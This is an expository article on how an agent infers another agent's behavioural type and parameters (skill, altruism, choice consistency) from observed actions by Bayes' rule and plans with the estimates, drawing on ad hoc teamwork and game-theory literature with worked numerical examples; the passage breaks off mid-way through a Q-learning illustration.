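# Inferring other agents' types and parameters from behaviour, and planning with the estimates

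## What it means to infer another agent's type and parameters

Inferring another agent's type and parameters means working out from its behaviour which rule it uses to choose its actions and what numbers the rule contains. This problem in artificial intelligence and game theory arises whenever a robot, program or person has to act with or against an unfamiliar agent, with no chance to agree on anything beforehand.

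Suppose two robots have to clear heavy items from a floor. Each robot and each item has a skill level between 0 and 1. The robots can lift an item together only if both stand next to it, both pull at the same moment, and their levels add up to at least the item's level. Robot A has level 0.4 and does not know its partner's level, so an item of level 0.7 is worth walking to only if the partner has 0.3 or more. A also doesn't know how the partner chooses where to go or how much it can see. The partner may head for the furthest item it can see, or for the heaviest one it can lift alone, or it may guess where A is going and go there too. It may see the whole floor or only a narrow cone. A cannot ask about any of this and can only watch where the partner goes. *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) uses a grid-world version of this task,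 called level-based foraging, as its test bed.

### Types, parameters and beliefs

A *type* is a hypothesis about how an agent behaves, expressed as a rule that maps what the agent has observed to probabilities over its next actions. For example, "go to the furthest visible item" becomes a type once it is specified in enough detail to give a probability for each possible action. The rule can be any program. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) treats it as a black box that takes in the *history* (the record of states and actions so far) and returns action probabilities.

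A *parameter* is an unknown number inside a type, such as the partner's skill level or the radius of its view. The *type space* is the set of types that the reasoning agent considers possible. The reasoning agent's *belief* is the set of probabilities it assigns to those types and their parameter values, given what it has seen. A *best response* is the course of action with the highest expected return against a given prediction of the others' behaviour.

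With these in place, A observes the partner's latest action, raises the probability of the types that predicted it well and lowers the rest, plans a best response to the updated belief, acts, and repeats the cycle. Because each type specifies behaviour in every situation, A can also compute what the partner would probably do in situations that have not yet occurred, which it could not do from a record of past moves alone.

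### Bayes' rule for types

Write θ for a type, P(θ) for its probability before any observation (the *prior*), H for the history, and π(a | H, θ) for the probability that an agent of type θ takes action a after H. The rule, as Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, set it out, is

P(θ | H) = P(θ) · L(H | θ) / Σ P(θ′) · L(H | θ′)

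where the sum runs over all types θ′ in the type space. L(H | θ) is the likelihood: the product, over all past steps, of the probabilities that type θ gave to the actions the partner really took.

Suppose the partner repeatedly comes to a fork. Type 1 goes left with probability 0.8 and type 2 with probability 0.3, and A initially assigns each type a probability of 0.5. The partner goes left. Type 1 now has weight 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and type 2 has 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the probability of type 1 is 0.40 / 0.55, or 0.73. After a second left move, the weights are 0.32 and 0.045, and the probability of type 1 is 0.88. If the partner had gone right the second time, the weights would have been 0.08 and 0.105, and the probability of type 1 would have dropped to 0.43, slightly below the initial 0.5.

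Each left move multiplies the odds of type 1 against type 2 by 8/3, and each right move multiplies them by 2/7. If the partner is of type 1, the logarithm of the odds grows by about 0.53 per move on average, so A should need around nine moves to become 99% sure. A learns this quickly because the two types go left with very different probabilities. If those probabilities were 0.55 and 0.45 instead, A would need roughly 230 moves to be as sure. If a type gives probability zero to something the partner then does, that type's probability becomes zero and no later evidence can raise it.

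The belief matters because it changes what A should do. Suppose A earns a point only when it takes the same branch as its partner. For each of its actions, A averages the payoff over the partner's possible actions under each type, then over the types in proportion to its belief. At the start, the predicted chance of a left move is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55, so A should go left. If the partner's first move is to the right, the probability of type 1 falls to 0.22 and the predicted chance of a left move falls to 0.41, so A should go right. In longer tasks, a planner must also count future payoffs, which is much harder.

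The same rule applies to parameters. Each hypothesis becomes a pair, a type θ and a value p for its parameters, and the likelihood becomes the product of the probabilities π(a | H, θ, p). The computation changes because p can take infinitely many values.

### What the numbers inside a type describe

Parameters fall into three rough groups. Some describe an agent's abilities, such as how much it can lift, how far it sees and how wide its field of view is. Others describe how it learns or plans. An agent that learns by trial and error has a learning rate, which sets how strongly each new reward shifts its estimates, and an exploration rate, which sets how often it tries something at random. A game-playing program has a search depth, the number of moves it looks ahead. The third group describes preferences, such as the weights an agent puts on competing goals, or its altruism level, the weight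 it gives to others' rewards relative to its own.

The borders between these families are not sharp. A discount rate, which makes later rewards count for less, could be classed as a way of thinking or as a preference. One type can also include parameters from more than one family. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, a survey by Albrecht and Stone (2018), describes work from the 1990s in which Carmel and Markovitch modelled an opponent in games such as checkers by its search depth and the weights it gives to features of the board. Their method fitted one set of weights for each candidate depth and kept the depth and weights that best explained the opponent's moves.

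The distinction matters because parameters from different families can explain the same action. If the partner walks past an item, it may be too weak to lift the item, may not have seen it, or may care more about something else. In these cases A should, respectively, come and help, do nothing, or stop counting on the partner for that item. A often cannot rule out any of the three explanations from a single observation.

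Giving types parameters means that A doesn't need a separate type for every parameter value. Bayes' rule would allow A to treat "furthest item, skill 0.3" and "furthest item, skill 0.4" as two types, but Albrecht and Stone point out that covering n parameter settings this way requires storing n copies of the same program and running all of them after every observation. Their foraging types have three parameters each (skill, view radius and view angle). With ten values for each parameter, A would need 1,000 copies of each type, so with four types it would run 4,000 programs per time step and still miss every value between the grid points. If A instead keeps one current estimate of each parameter for each type, it needs four programs and twelve numbers.

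However, A can find out how a black box's output depends on a parameter only by running it with different values. A changed estimate can also make the type's memory out of date. If A revises its guess about a partner's learning rate, everything it has computed about what that partner has learned so far is based on the old guess, and A may have to replay the history. Albrecht and Stone limit the computation by updating the estimates of only some types after each observation.

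### Where the approach comes from

The idea of a type comes from game theory. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, wanted to analyse games in which the players do not know each other's payoffs. One of his examples is two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs or financial resources. The first firm's price depends on what it believes about its rival's costs, what it believes the rival believes about its own costs, and so on without end.

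Harsanyi avoided the regress by putting everything private about a player, including what it knows about the others, into a single list of attributes that determines the player's "type". He then imagined a lottery drawing all the types before play begins. Everybody knows the odds, but each player sees only its own draw. This gives one ordinary game with a chance move at the start, which can be analysed with standard tools.

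Economists and mathematicians used the construction mainly to ask whether players who learn about each other reach an equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone. A robot's designer has a different problem, because the robot controls only its own actions, isn't given the odds of the lottery, and may have a partner that doesn't reason about types at all. Albrecht and colleagues therefore keep Harsanyi's types but drop the common knowledge, and they measure success by payoffs and completed tasks.

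Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) gave the problem its practical motivation in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, which challenged AI researchers to build an agent that cooperates well with teammates it has never met. In their opening example, a cyclist falls and injures himself in a park in a foreign country. Several strangers run to help, but they have no common language and don't know who has a phone or first-aid training. Stone and colleagues expected robots from different makers to face the same situation, for instance after an earthquake.

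They also proposed testing a candidate agent by substituting it for a randomly chosen member of a team that can do the task, then recording the team's score. The test is repeated over many tasks and teams, and candidates are compared by their total scores. Cooperating with unfamiliar teammates without prior agreement on how to coordinate has since been called *ad hoc teamwork*.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy combined the two lines of work. They added states and time to Harsanyi's games, let the user supply the list of types, and combined the belief over types with long-term planning in a method they named Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) reports that updating a belief by Bayes' rule had become the dominant way of inferring a teammate's type. The survey divides ad hoc teamwork into representing what the agent knows,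 modelling the teammates, selecting actions and adapting to changes. It assumes that teammates share an objective, but type-based inference does not require this and also works on opponents, for instance in poker.

The types used to come from experts or recorded data. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) instead uses a language model to generate the agent's possible goals, initial beliefs and action costs from a description of the situation, all of which start with equal probability.

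### Choosing among types or fitting a whole model

Much opponent modelling instead builds a model of the other player from its moves alone. The classic example is *fictitious play*, which Brown proposed in 1951. It counts how often the opponent has taken each action and treats the frequencies as its strategy. An opponent that reacts to past events needs a richer model, with separate frequencies for each recent history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with their length. According to the survey by Albrecht and Stone, there can be up to mⁿ distributions for n past observations with m possible values each. In a game with two players and two actions, looking back three rounds requires 4³ = 64 distributions, and each collects data only when its own history occurs. By comparison, a belief over ten types has nine free numbers, and every move can change all of them.

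It is harder to say how much data this saves in practice. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy write in *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs over Policy Types* that ordinary methods for learning to interact often need thousands of trials even on the simplest tasks. In their experiments on 78 repeated games with two actions per player, the type-based agent often identified its opponent after 3 to 5 rounds, and usually in under 20.

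The comparison isn't like-for-like, because the thousands of trials come from earlier work by others on methods that start with no hypotheses. The type-based agent, by contrast, was given a list of ten types that always included the right one. Picking one of ten equally likely types takes about 3.3 bits of information, and a choice between two actions reveals at most one bit, so 3 to 5 rounds is close to the fastest possible. The result is good evidence that *choosing* among types is quick, but it doesn't measure the difficulty of writing a list that includes the right type, which is now the hard part of the problem.

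A fitted model is, however, more flexible than a belief over types. It can come to match any behaviour that its structure can express, including behaviour nobody thought of, whereas a belief over types can only redistribute probability among the types on the list. If the partner follows a rule that is not on the list, the probabilities still add up to one, and they do not reveal that every candidate is wrong.

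The two approaches differ less than they seem to, though. In 2011 experiments described in Albrecht and Stone's survey, Barrett and colleagues found that their agent could still do well in a pursuit game when the true types were missing from its list, provided that sufficiently similar ones were present. A type can also be a learning algorithm, such as fictitious play, listed alongside handwritten rules. Types with parameters fall between the two approaches, since most of their structure is given in advance and a few numbers are left to fit.

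### What the method usually takes for granted

The basic version relies on assumptions that may well not hold for a real partner. Albrecht and Stone explicitly assume that the reasoning agent sees the other's past actions. This is trivial in a grid world, but a soccer robot sees only that the ball has changed direction and has to infer that somebody passed it. They also assume that the reasoning agent has all the information that affects the other's decisions. Robot A can predict what a partner with a narrow view will do only because A sees the entire floor and can work out what lies inside the partner's cone of vision.

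Everything above about beliefs converging on the right answer depends on the true type being in the type space. This is probably the hardest of the assumptions to defend outside a laboratory.

Finally, the parameters are assumed to stay fixed, and in the simplest case the partner also keeps one type throughout. A fixed type can still describe changing behaviour. For example, a partner that learns at a constant rate acts differently every day, but its type and learning rate stay the same. The assumption does exclude a partner whose skill drops as its battery runs down, or a person who tries one strategy for a while and then another. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy encountered such strategy changes when members of the public played Rock-Paper-Scissors against their program at a science exhibition. They gave recent moves more weight so that the program's belief could catch up when a player switched.

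## Choosing the types, parameters and response model

Before robot A can update a belief from its partner's behaviour, its designer has to choose which types to consider, which of their parameters to estimate, and a response model that turns a partner's preferences into probabilities over its actions. A bad choice here can leave the robot confident in a wrong answer, even if its updating and planning are exactly right.

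### Where the types come from

The simplest source of types is an expert who writes a few rules, like those suggested for robot A's partner. This needs no data and anybody can read the rules, but they cover only what the expert thought of.

A program can also learn types from earlier partners. In their survey, Albrecht and Stone describe a 2003 method by Rovatsos and colleagues that stores known opponents as finite automata, which move between a fixed set of internal states as the game goes on. When the agent meets a new opponent, the method either picks the closest stored automaton or adds another one, up to a fixed maximum. Barrett and colleagues (2013) learned decision trees from past teammates and adapted them to new ones. Types learned this way are based on how somebody has behaved, but they describe only the partners the agent has already met.

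A third option is to generate types automatically from the task, by search or, more recently, with a language model. This can produce types that no expert would have written, but also far too many. Because the agent has to run every type after each observation, Albrecht and colleagues advise keeping the list short.

It is often better to describe what the partner wants than what it does. "Wants points for itself and, half as much, for others" gives a prediction for any choice with known payoffs, while "goes left with probability 0.8" gives one for a single fork. Albrecht and Stone call the inference of such preferences *utility reconstruction*. One of their examples is the work of Gal and colleagues (2004), who described people's utilities in simple games as weighted sums of social factors such as fairness and total welfare. Gal and colleagues learned several weight profiles from human play,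 then averaged over the profiles to choose actions. Each profile works as a type, and the weights are its parameters. This approach also requires an assumption about how reliably people act on their preferences.

### Which numbers to leave free

A parameter is worth estimating if different values lead to different behaviour in situations the agent will see. Hula, Vilares and colleagues (2018) used this test in *A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction*, where they modelled a ten-round game in which one player invests money with another, who decides how much to send back. They allowed only three levels of guilt (0, 0.4 and 1), because any level from 0.5 upwards produced essentially the same play as 1. They also cut the longest planning depth from seven steps to four, because four gave very similar play, and used the saved computing time for another parameter. Even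 so, the seven parameters in their final model allow 3 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 8 × 5 × 5 = 28,800 combinations.

Hula and colleagues also separate the parameters that the players learn about, such as the partner's guilt, from those that only the experimenter fits afterwards. A robot's designer can similarly estimate a few parameters during the interaction and fix the rest in advance from earlier data.

*Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) provides some evidence on whether a few discrete types are enough for social preferences, though it concerns how people form predictions. In the experiment, 83 participants watched four computer characters choose between ways of splitting points and predicted what each would choose next. A model with a probability distribution over a grid of self-interest and altruism weights fit the participants' predictions with a total negative log-likelihood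 of 5,811 (lower is better). Random guessing scored 13,272, and the best of more than 15,000 models that allowed only a handful of types scored about 8,470.

A coarse grid with 25 points gave substantively similar results to a fine one, so the fineness of the grid didn't explain the difference. The models with few types used points from that same coarse grid, and they seem to have failed because they gave zero probability to all the other points.

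Short lists can still be useful for robots. One of the losing models started with the exact mix of characters in the experiment, and its score of 17,381 was the worst in the main comparison. It was bad at describing the participants, who didn't have that information. But its list would be hard to improve on for a machine playing against those four characters.

### Three formulas for concern for others

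Suppose a choice gives the partner x points and the other player y points. If the partner cares at all about the other player, its utility must depend on y.

The linear altruism model adds the other's reward with a weight λ, the altruism level:

U = x + λ·y

*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) uses this form, with y as the average over the other players when there are several. At λ = 0 the partner ignores others, at λ = 1 it values their reward as much as its own, and at λ = −1 it would give up a point to make the other lose one. If everybody in a group has λ = −1, the utilities always sum to zero and the game is pure conflict. If all n players in a group have λ = n − 1, everybody wants to maximise the group's total reward.

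The model assumes that λ stays the same whoever the partner is dealing with, and that players know each other's intrinsic rewards (what each values for itself). Villin and Dimitrakakis consider the second assumption reasonable for people who know each other. It is harder to accept for strangers, the usual case in ad hoc teamwork.

Social value orientation (SVO), which comes from psychology, writes the same trade-off as an angle φ:

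U = cos φ · x + sin φ · y

*The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (Calderone and Oishi, 2024) uses the formula with costs instead of rewards, which doesn't change its structure. An angle of 0° is selfish, 45° weights both players equally, 90° counts only the other player, and −90° is purely competitive. The paper leaves out angles beyond 90° in either direction because they would mean that the player wants to hurt itself. Engineers have used the angle to predict how human drivers merge and turn.

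The two formulas rank all options the same way if λ = tan φ, for any angle φ strictly between −90° and 90°. In that range cos φ is positive, so dividing the angle formula by it gives x + tan φ · y without changing the ranking. An angle of 45° corresponds to λ = 1, and an angle of about 26.6° to λ = 0.5. Angles of −90° and 90° have no counterpart because λ would have to be infinite.

The choice of units still affects the prior. A uniform prior over angles from 0° to 90° gives a 50% chance that λ is above 1, meaning that the partner cares more about others than about itself. A uniform prior over λ from 0 to 1 rules out such partners.

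The same social value orientation (SVO) angle can also give different weights in different implementations, so it helps to check what the angle multiplies when reusing someone else's code. In one of the methods in Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, the SVO term is added to the agent's ordinary learning signal. The agent's own score then has weight 1 + a·cos φ and the others' average score has weight a·sin φ, where φ is the SVO angle and a is the strength of the social term. With a = 1 and φ = 45°, the others' average gets about 0.41 times the weight of the agent's own score, although 45° nominally means equal concern.

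The third formula is about inequality. Economists know it as the guilt half of the Fehr-Schmidt model:

U = x − α·max(x − y, 0)

Here α is the weight on the penalty for being ahead (guilt). Hula and colleagues use this version. The full model also penalises being behind (envy). Mohamed and colleagues write α for envy and β for guilt, so one has to check what each letter means before comparing values across papers.

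### Where guilt and altruism come apart

When the partner is ahead, its guilt utility equals (1 − α)·x + α·y. For α below 1, this ranks options exactly as altruism does with λ = α/(1 − α). When the partner is level or behind, the guilt term disappears and only its own points count. At α = 1, the utility is the smaller of the two payoffs.

Suppose the partner chooses between (own 3, other 6) and (own 4, other 4). An altruistic partner with λ = 1 values these options at 9 and 8, so it gives up a point of its own payoff and picks (3, 6). It makes this choice whenever λ exceeds 0.5. A guilty partner with α = 1 values the options at 3 and 4, so it picks (4, 4). It does so for any α, because it isn't ahead in either option and the guilt term is zero.

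Many common tests can't distinguish a desire to help the other person from a desire to reduce inequality. Stanley and colleagues note that in the standard dictator game, where one person divides a fixed sum, giving more to the other also reduces the gap between the two, so a generous split could come from either motive. They instead drew all four payoffs of each choice at random from 1 to 5. This allows 625 choices, including ones where helping the other widens the gap.

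They then fitted 526 different utility functions to the choices and predictions of 73 students. The best one had separate terms for self-interest, altruism, envy and guilt, and let sensitivity to payoffs grow faster or slower than the payoffs. Including an altruism term improved the score by 448 on average, and splitting the comparison with others into envy and guilt improved it by 473. The researchers treat a difference of 10 as decisive. Most students gave some weight to the stranger's points but about nine times as much to their own. This would be a λ of roughly 0.11 if the other terms are ignored.

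A robot shouldn't simply copy the seven-parameter function. In simulations with 73 artificial players, Stanley and colleagues' procedure consistently identified the right function only with more than 76 games per player. Ten choices by a new partner are therefore too few to select a functional form. The form has to come from earlier data, and the ten choices can then be used to estimate one or two parameters. When the researchers allowed a second function, it described 37 of the 73 students better than the best single function did.

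### From preferences to probabilities

A utility function ranks an agent's options, but Bayes' rule needs the probability that the agent chooses each one. The response model converts utilities into these probabilities.

The strictest response model is exact best response, where the partner always takes the option with the highest utility. This is a bad choice for inference because it assigns zero probability to any mistake, so a single mistake would permanently rule out the partner's true type.

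The standard alternative is the *logit* model, also known as softmax or Boltzmann choice:

P(a) = exp(β·U(a)) / Σ exp(β·U(b))

The sum runs over all available actions b, and in a longer task U(a) stands for the expected return after action a. The parameter β is the choice consistency. As *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016) explains, the partner chooses uniformly at random when β is 0 and approaches exact best response as β grows. For values in between, mistakes that lose more utility are less likely. Some papers use the temperature τ = 1/β instead, and game theorists often write λ for β. This λ is unrelated to altruism.

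With two options, only the difference in utility matters, and the chance of choosing B over A is 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(U(B) − U(A)))). If B is better by one point and β = 1, this chance is 0.73. β depends on the units of the payoffs. Doubling every payoff and halving β leaves all predictions unchanged, so a β from one experiment means little in another. Hula and colleagues used values between 1/4 and 1, which they say look small because their game involves large numbers of points.

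A partner with SVO angle φ and consistency β behaves exactly like one with λ = tan φ and consistency β·cos φ, which is 0.71β at 45°. If a designer uses one fixed β for all types, a strongly prosocial type's choices will therefore be slightly noisier under the SVO formula than under the λ formula.

### When both agents are choosing

If the partner's payoff also depends on what the observer does, the partner has to predict the observer's actions, and the response model has to include how the partner makes that prediction.

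Suppose two robots choose simultaneously between a shared heavy item and a light item of their own. The heavy item is worth 4 to each robot if both go to it, and nothing to a robot that goes alone. Each light item is worth 1 to its robot. If the other robot goes to the heavy item with probability q, going there is worth 4q on average, so the exact best response is to go there whenever q is above 1/4. Both robots going to the heavy item is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both going to their light items.

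In a *quantal response equilibrium*, each robot responds noisily to the other's noisy play and correctly predicts the other's choice probabilities. With the logit model and β = 1, a robot that expects the other to go to the heavy item with probability q goes there itself with probability 1 / (1 + exp(1 − 4q)). The equilibrium is the value of q that this formula maps to itself, about 0.94. As β goes to infinity, quantal response equilibria approach Nash equilibria.

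A game can have more than one quantal response equilibrium for given rewards, although Villin and Dimitrakakis write that this equilibrium, unlike a Nash equilibrium, is unique. At β = 4 the same game has three, in which the chance of going to the heavy item is about 0.03, about 0.13 and almost 1. An observer who uses this model with fairly consistent agents may therefore still have to work out which equilibrium they are playing.

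*Limited-depth reasoning* drops the requirement that predictions be correct. A level-0 robot acts without any strategy, usually at random, and a level-1 robot responds to level 0. In the example, level 0 goes to the heavy item half the time. An exact level-1 robot always goes there, and a noisy one with β = 1 does so with probability 0.73. A noisy level-2 robot that expects to meet level 1 does so with probability 0.87. In a *cognitive hierarchy*, each level responds to a mixture of all lower levels instead of just the one below. *Non-strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)* (2022) defines quantal cognitive hierarchy, the version with logit noise.

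The higher levels in these models all build on level 0, which the designer has to specify. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) compares several such models on centipede games, in which players take turns to either take a growing pot or pass. Its level-0 player takes or passes with equal probability at each stage because earlier work had found that this matched experimental data best, but a designer may have no such data for a new task.

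For a first meeting, limited reasoning depth is probably a more believable assumption than equilibrium, since strangers have had no chance to learn to predict each other correctly. Equilibrium makes more sense for agents with a long shared history. The model needs a further extension if partners also take into account that someone is drawing conclusions about them.

### A worked example

The differences between these models disappear when only one side acts, which makes that case a good place to see the inference on its own. Suppose the partner repeatedly chooses between two options:

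- option A gives the partner 6 and the observer 0;
- option B gives each of them 4.

The observer considers three altruism levels, λ = 0, 0.5 and 1, and initially gives each a probability of 1/3. Option A is worth 6 to the partner and option B is worth 4 + 4λ, so the value of B minus the value of A is 4λ − 2. This difference is −2 for the selfish partner (λ = 0), 0 for the partner with λ = 0.5, and +2 for the altruist (λ = 1).

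With β = 1, the logit model gives B a probability of 0.119, 0.5 and 0.881 under the three hypotheses about the partner. When the partner picks B, the observer divides each probability by their sum, 1.5, because the priors are equal, and gets updated beliefs of 0.08, 0.33 and 0.59. After a second B, the beliefs are 0.01, 0.24 and 0.75. The table compares these beliefs with those for β = 0.25.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
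|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of B, β = 1 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.881 |
| Belief after one B | 0.079 | 0.333 | 0.587 |
| Belief after two Bs | 0.014 | 0.240 | 0.746 |
| Chance of B, β = 0.25 | 0.378 | 0.500 | 0.622 |
| Belief after one B | 0.252 | 0.333 | 0.415 |
| Belief after two Bs | 0.183 | 0.321 | 0.497 |

With the lower β, the same choice is much weaker evidence about the partner. One B multiplies the odds of λ = 1 against λ = 0 by 7.4 when β = 1 but only by 1.6 when β = 0.25, so four Bs at the lower β provide as much evidence as one B at the higher. After one B, the observer expects another with probability 0.69 when β = 1 and 0.52 when β = 0.25, barely above the initial 0.5.

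Stanley and colleagues found the same effect on a larger scale by simulating 945 combinations of artificial choosers and observers for 24 rounds each. The correlation between true and inferred altruism was 0.93 to 0.95 for the most consistent third of choosers and 0.80 to 0.84 for the noisiest third.

But repeated choices of B don't distinguish altruism from guilt. Under the guilt formula, option A is worth 6 − 6α and option B is worth 4, so any partner with α above 1/3 also prefers B. To tell the two apart, the observer needs to see a choice like (3, 6) against (4, 4).

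### What a wrong β does to the inferred altruism

So far the observer knew β. Suppose instead that the partner is a full altruist (λ = 1) but erratic (β = 0.25), while the observer assumes β = 1. The partner picks B about 62% of the time. If β were 1, an altruist would pick B 88% of the time and an agent with λ = 0.5 would pick it 50% of the time. The observed 62% fits λ = 0.5 far better, so the observer's belief converges on that value. The odds against the true value reach 99 to 1 after about 25 choices on average, and they keep growing with more data.

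If the observer can consider any value of λ, the estimate from many such choices satisfies

estimated λ − 0.5 = (true β / assumed β) · (true λ − 0.5)

In this example the estimate is 0.625 instead of 1. An equally erratic selfish partner is estimated at 0.375 instead of 0, so overestimating β makes everybody look moderately altruistic. Underestimating β exaggerates the differences between partners. If the true β is 1 and the observer assumes 0.25, the altruist is estimated at 2.5 and the selfish partner at −1.5, which would make the selfish partner seem malicious.

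This is compatible with *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), which finds that the Boltzmann model is robust to any error in β when inferring rewards from behaviour. That analysis leaves the whole reward function free, so an error in β only multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same constant, which doesn't change what the agent prefers. The formula x + λ·y fixes the weight on the partner's own points at 1, so an error in β leads to an error in the estimate of λ.

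One remedy is to set β to 1, estimate both weights and report their ratio. Estimating β as well would be a mistake, because multiplying both weights by a constant and dividing β by it leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Stanley and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. Their fitting procedure often failed to converge until they added a small penalty on large weights.

The alternative is to keep x + λ·y and learn β separately. Repeated choices between A and B are not enough, because the observer can infer only the product β·(4λ − 2) from them. The observer can estimate β from choices that affect only the partner's payoff. If the partner can take or decline one extra point while the observer's payoff stays the same, it takes the point with probability 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.56 at β = 0.25, whatever its λ. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) similarly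 notes that estimating β for a person who rates a language model's answers requires a calibration reward function.

The robustness result doesn't extend to the discount rate or the assumed effects of actions. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* also finds that arbitrarily small errors in either can in principle cause large errors in what a wide range of methods infer. For types that plan ahead, getting the partner's discount rate right therefore matters at least as much as getting β right.

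### Mistakes that are not random

The logit model treats every departure from the best option as random noise. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), it is still the standard model of human choice in training from human feedback, even though real errors are often systematic. Suppose the partner habitually picks the option on the left, and option B is always on the left. The observer will conclude that the partner is an altruist, whatever the value of β, unless option B sometimes appears on the right.

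*Human irrationality* (2021) measures how much the choice of response model can matter. In simulations, a robot inferred the rewards of artificial people with various irrationalities, using either the correct model of the irrationality or a logit model with β = 10. Using the wrong model harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. For example, a short-sighted agent in a grid world sees at most four steps ahead, so it walks to a nearby reward without seeing a more distant one. A robot that assumes logit choice concludes that the distant reward can't be worth much more than the nearby one, even though the agent never compared them.

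*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) compares a default β of 1, a fitted β and the true model of the bias. Fitting β helped to some extent, but the fitted value couldn't always replace the true model. For short-sighted people, a similar β worked across different reward functions. The best value varied more for over-optimistic people, so a β learned for them in one task is less likely to work in the next. If the designer suspects a particular bias, adding it as a separate type seems better than relying on a fitted β.

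### When the action isn't what the agent intended

Noise can also enter after the decision. A partner may choose A but execute B because its gripper slips. *Execution noise* flips the partner's intended action with some probability ε, however serious the mistake.

In the example above, a selfish partner with perfect judgement and ε = 0.12 can't be told apart from a logit partner with β = 1, because both pick B about 12% of the time. Multiplying all payoffs by five separates them. The logit partner then picks B about once in 22,000 choices, while the first partner still picks it about 12% of the time.

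Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, studied what happens when an agent takes such slips into account. Their setting is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player earns 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for the reverse. Each player's intended move flips with probability ε. The question for an agent that sees a defection is whether the opponent meant it. If p is the prior probability that the opponent intended to cooperate, then

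P(intended to cooperate | defected) = ε·p / (ε·p + (1 − ε)·(1 − p))

The probability that the defection was a slip exceeds one half only if p is above 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, this probability is 0.68 when p = 0.95, so the defection was probably a slip, but 0.39 when p = 0.85, so it was probably deliberate.

One agent in the study treats intentions as hidden and infers them in this way. The other assumes that every executed move was intended. Both learn how the opponent reacts and choose moves based on the sum of expected payoff and expected information. Mahadew and Shock ran each agent against a copy of itself and against two fixed strategies, at noise levels from 0 to 0.25, with 30 repetitions of 5,000 rounds.

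When each agent played a copy of itself, the intention-inferring agent cooperated more than the face-value agent at ε = 0.05, with both copies cooperating in about 80% of rounds. The two agents were about equal near ε = 0.10. Between 0.10 and 0.15, cooperation among the intention-inferring agents dropped sharply from about 60% to 25%, and their score fell below that of the face-value agents, whose cooperation declined gradually.

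Mahadew and Shock argue that the collapse comes from deliberate retaliation, not from agents mistaking slips for hostility. By their calculation, a window of five rounds still let the agents tell the two apart well. But when one agent retaliates on purpose, the other correctly infers that it was on purpose and retaliates too. Each such episode lowers both agents' estimates of how likely the other is to cooperate, which makes another episode more likely.

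This spiral can't occur against Tit-for-Tat, which copies the opponent's last move and holds no beliefs. Mahadew and Shock report a consistent advantage for inferring intentions against it, but the advantage looks small. In the shorter runs they used for tuning, the two agents' scores with the selected settings differ by at most 0.01 points per round up to ε = 0.15, on a scale where mutual cooperation earns 3. Against Win-Stay Lose-Shift, which keeps its move after a good result and changes it after a bad one, both agents learned to exploit the opponent, but the forgiving one did so more slowly. Inferring intentions made almost no difference in the Stag Hunt, a coordination game where nobody gains by betraying a cooperator.

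The comparison also favours the intention-inferring agent because it is given the true ε and the face-value agent isn't. Mahadew and Shock acknowledge this, and mention that a face-value agent whose prior reflects the noise recovers much of the advantage. So the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of representing intentions from the benefit of having the noise level.

Near the threshold, the prior over the opponent's reactions had a larger effect than any of this. At ε = 0.15, pairs of intention-inferring agents cooperated in 26% of rounds when they began with a uniform prior, 14% when they began by expecting defection, and 71% when they began by expecting the other agent to return cooperation.

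## Updating types and continuous parameters together

The example above had only three possible altruism levels, so the observer could treat each as a separate hypothesis. Robot A can't do this with its foraging partner, whose rule is unknown and whose skill and view parameters can take any value in an interval.

Earlier methods usually inferred either types or continuous parameters, but not both. According to the survey by Albrecht and Stone, most used a finite list of types. Others estimated continuous parameters. For example, the poker program of Southey and colleagues (2005) kept Gaussian beliefs over the parameters of a single playing rule. Albrecht and Stone (2017) infer both types and parameters. Their method works with any type that A can run as a program, as long as each parameter lies in a known interval, and the designer doesn't have to derive an estimation formula for each parameter.

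### The update cycle

A starts with a prior over the types and, for each type, one guess for each of its parameters. After every observed action of the partner, A goes through these steps:

1. Choose which types to re-estimate.
2. Compute new parameter values for each chosen type.
3. If a type's memory depends on its parameters, bring the memory in line with the new values.
4. Leave the estimates of all other types as they were.
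5. Update the belief over all types, using the current estimates.

The last step is Bayes' rule applied to the newest action only:

P(θ | Hₜ) ∝ π(aₜ₋₁ | Hₜ₋₁, θ, pₜ) · P(θ | Hₜ₋₁)

Here aₜ₋₁ is the action A has just seen and pₜ is the current estimate for type θ. A then plans its own action. Because every type has specific parameter values by step 5, A can run the first four steps and then use an existing program for belief updating and planning without changing it.

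### When a new estimate changes the past

Albrecht and Stone illustrate the need for step 3 with Q-learning, a common form of learning by trial and error. A Q-learning agent keeps a table with a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. When it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it changes the entry to

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)]

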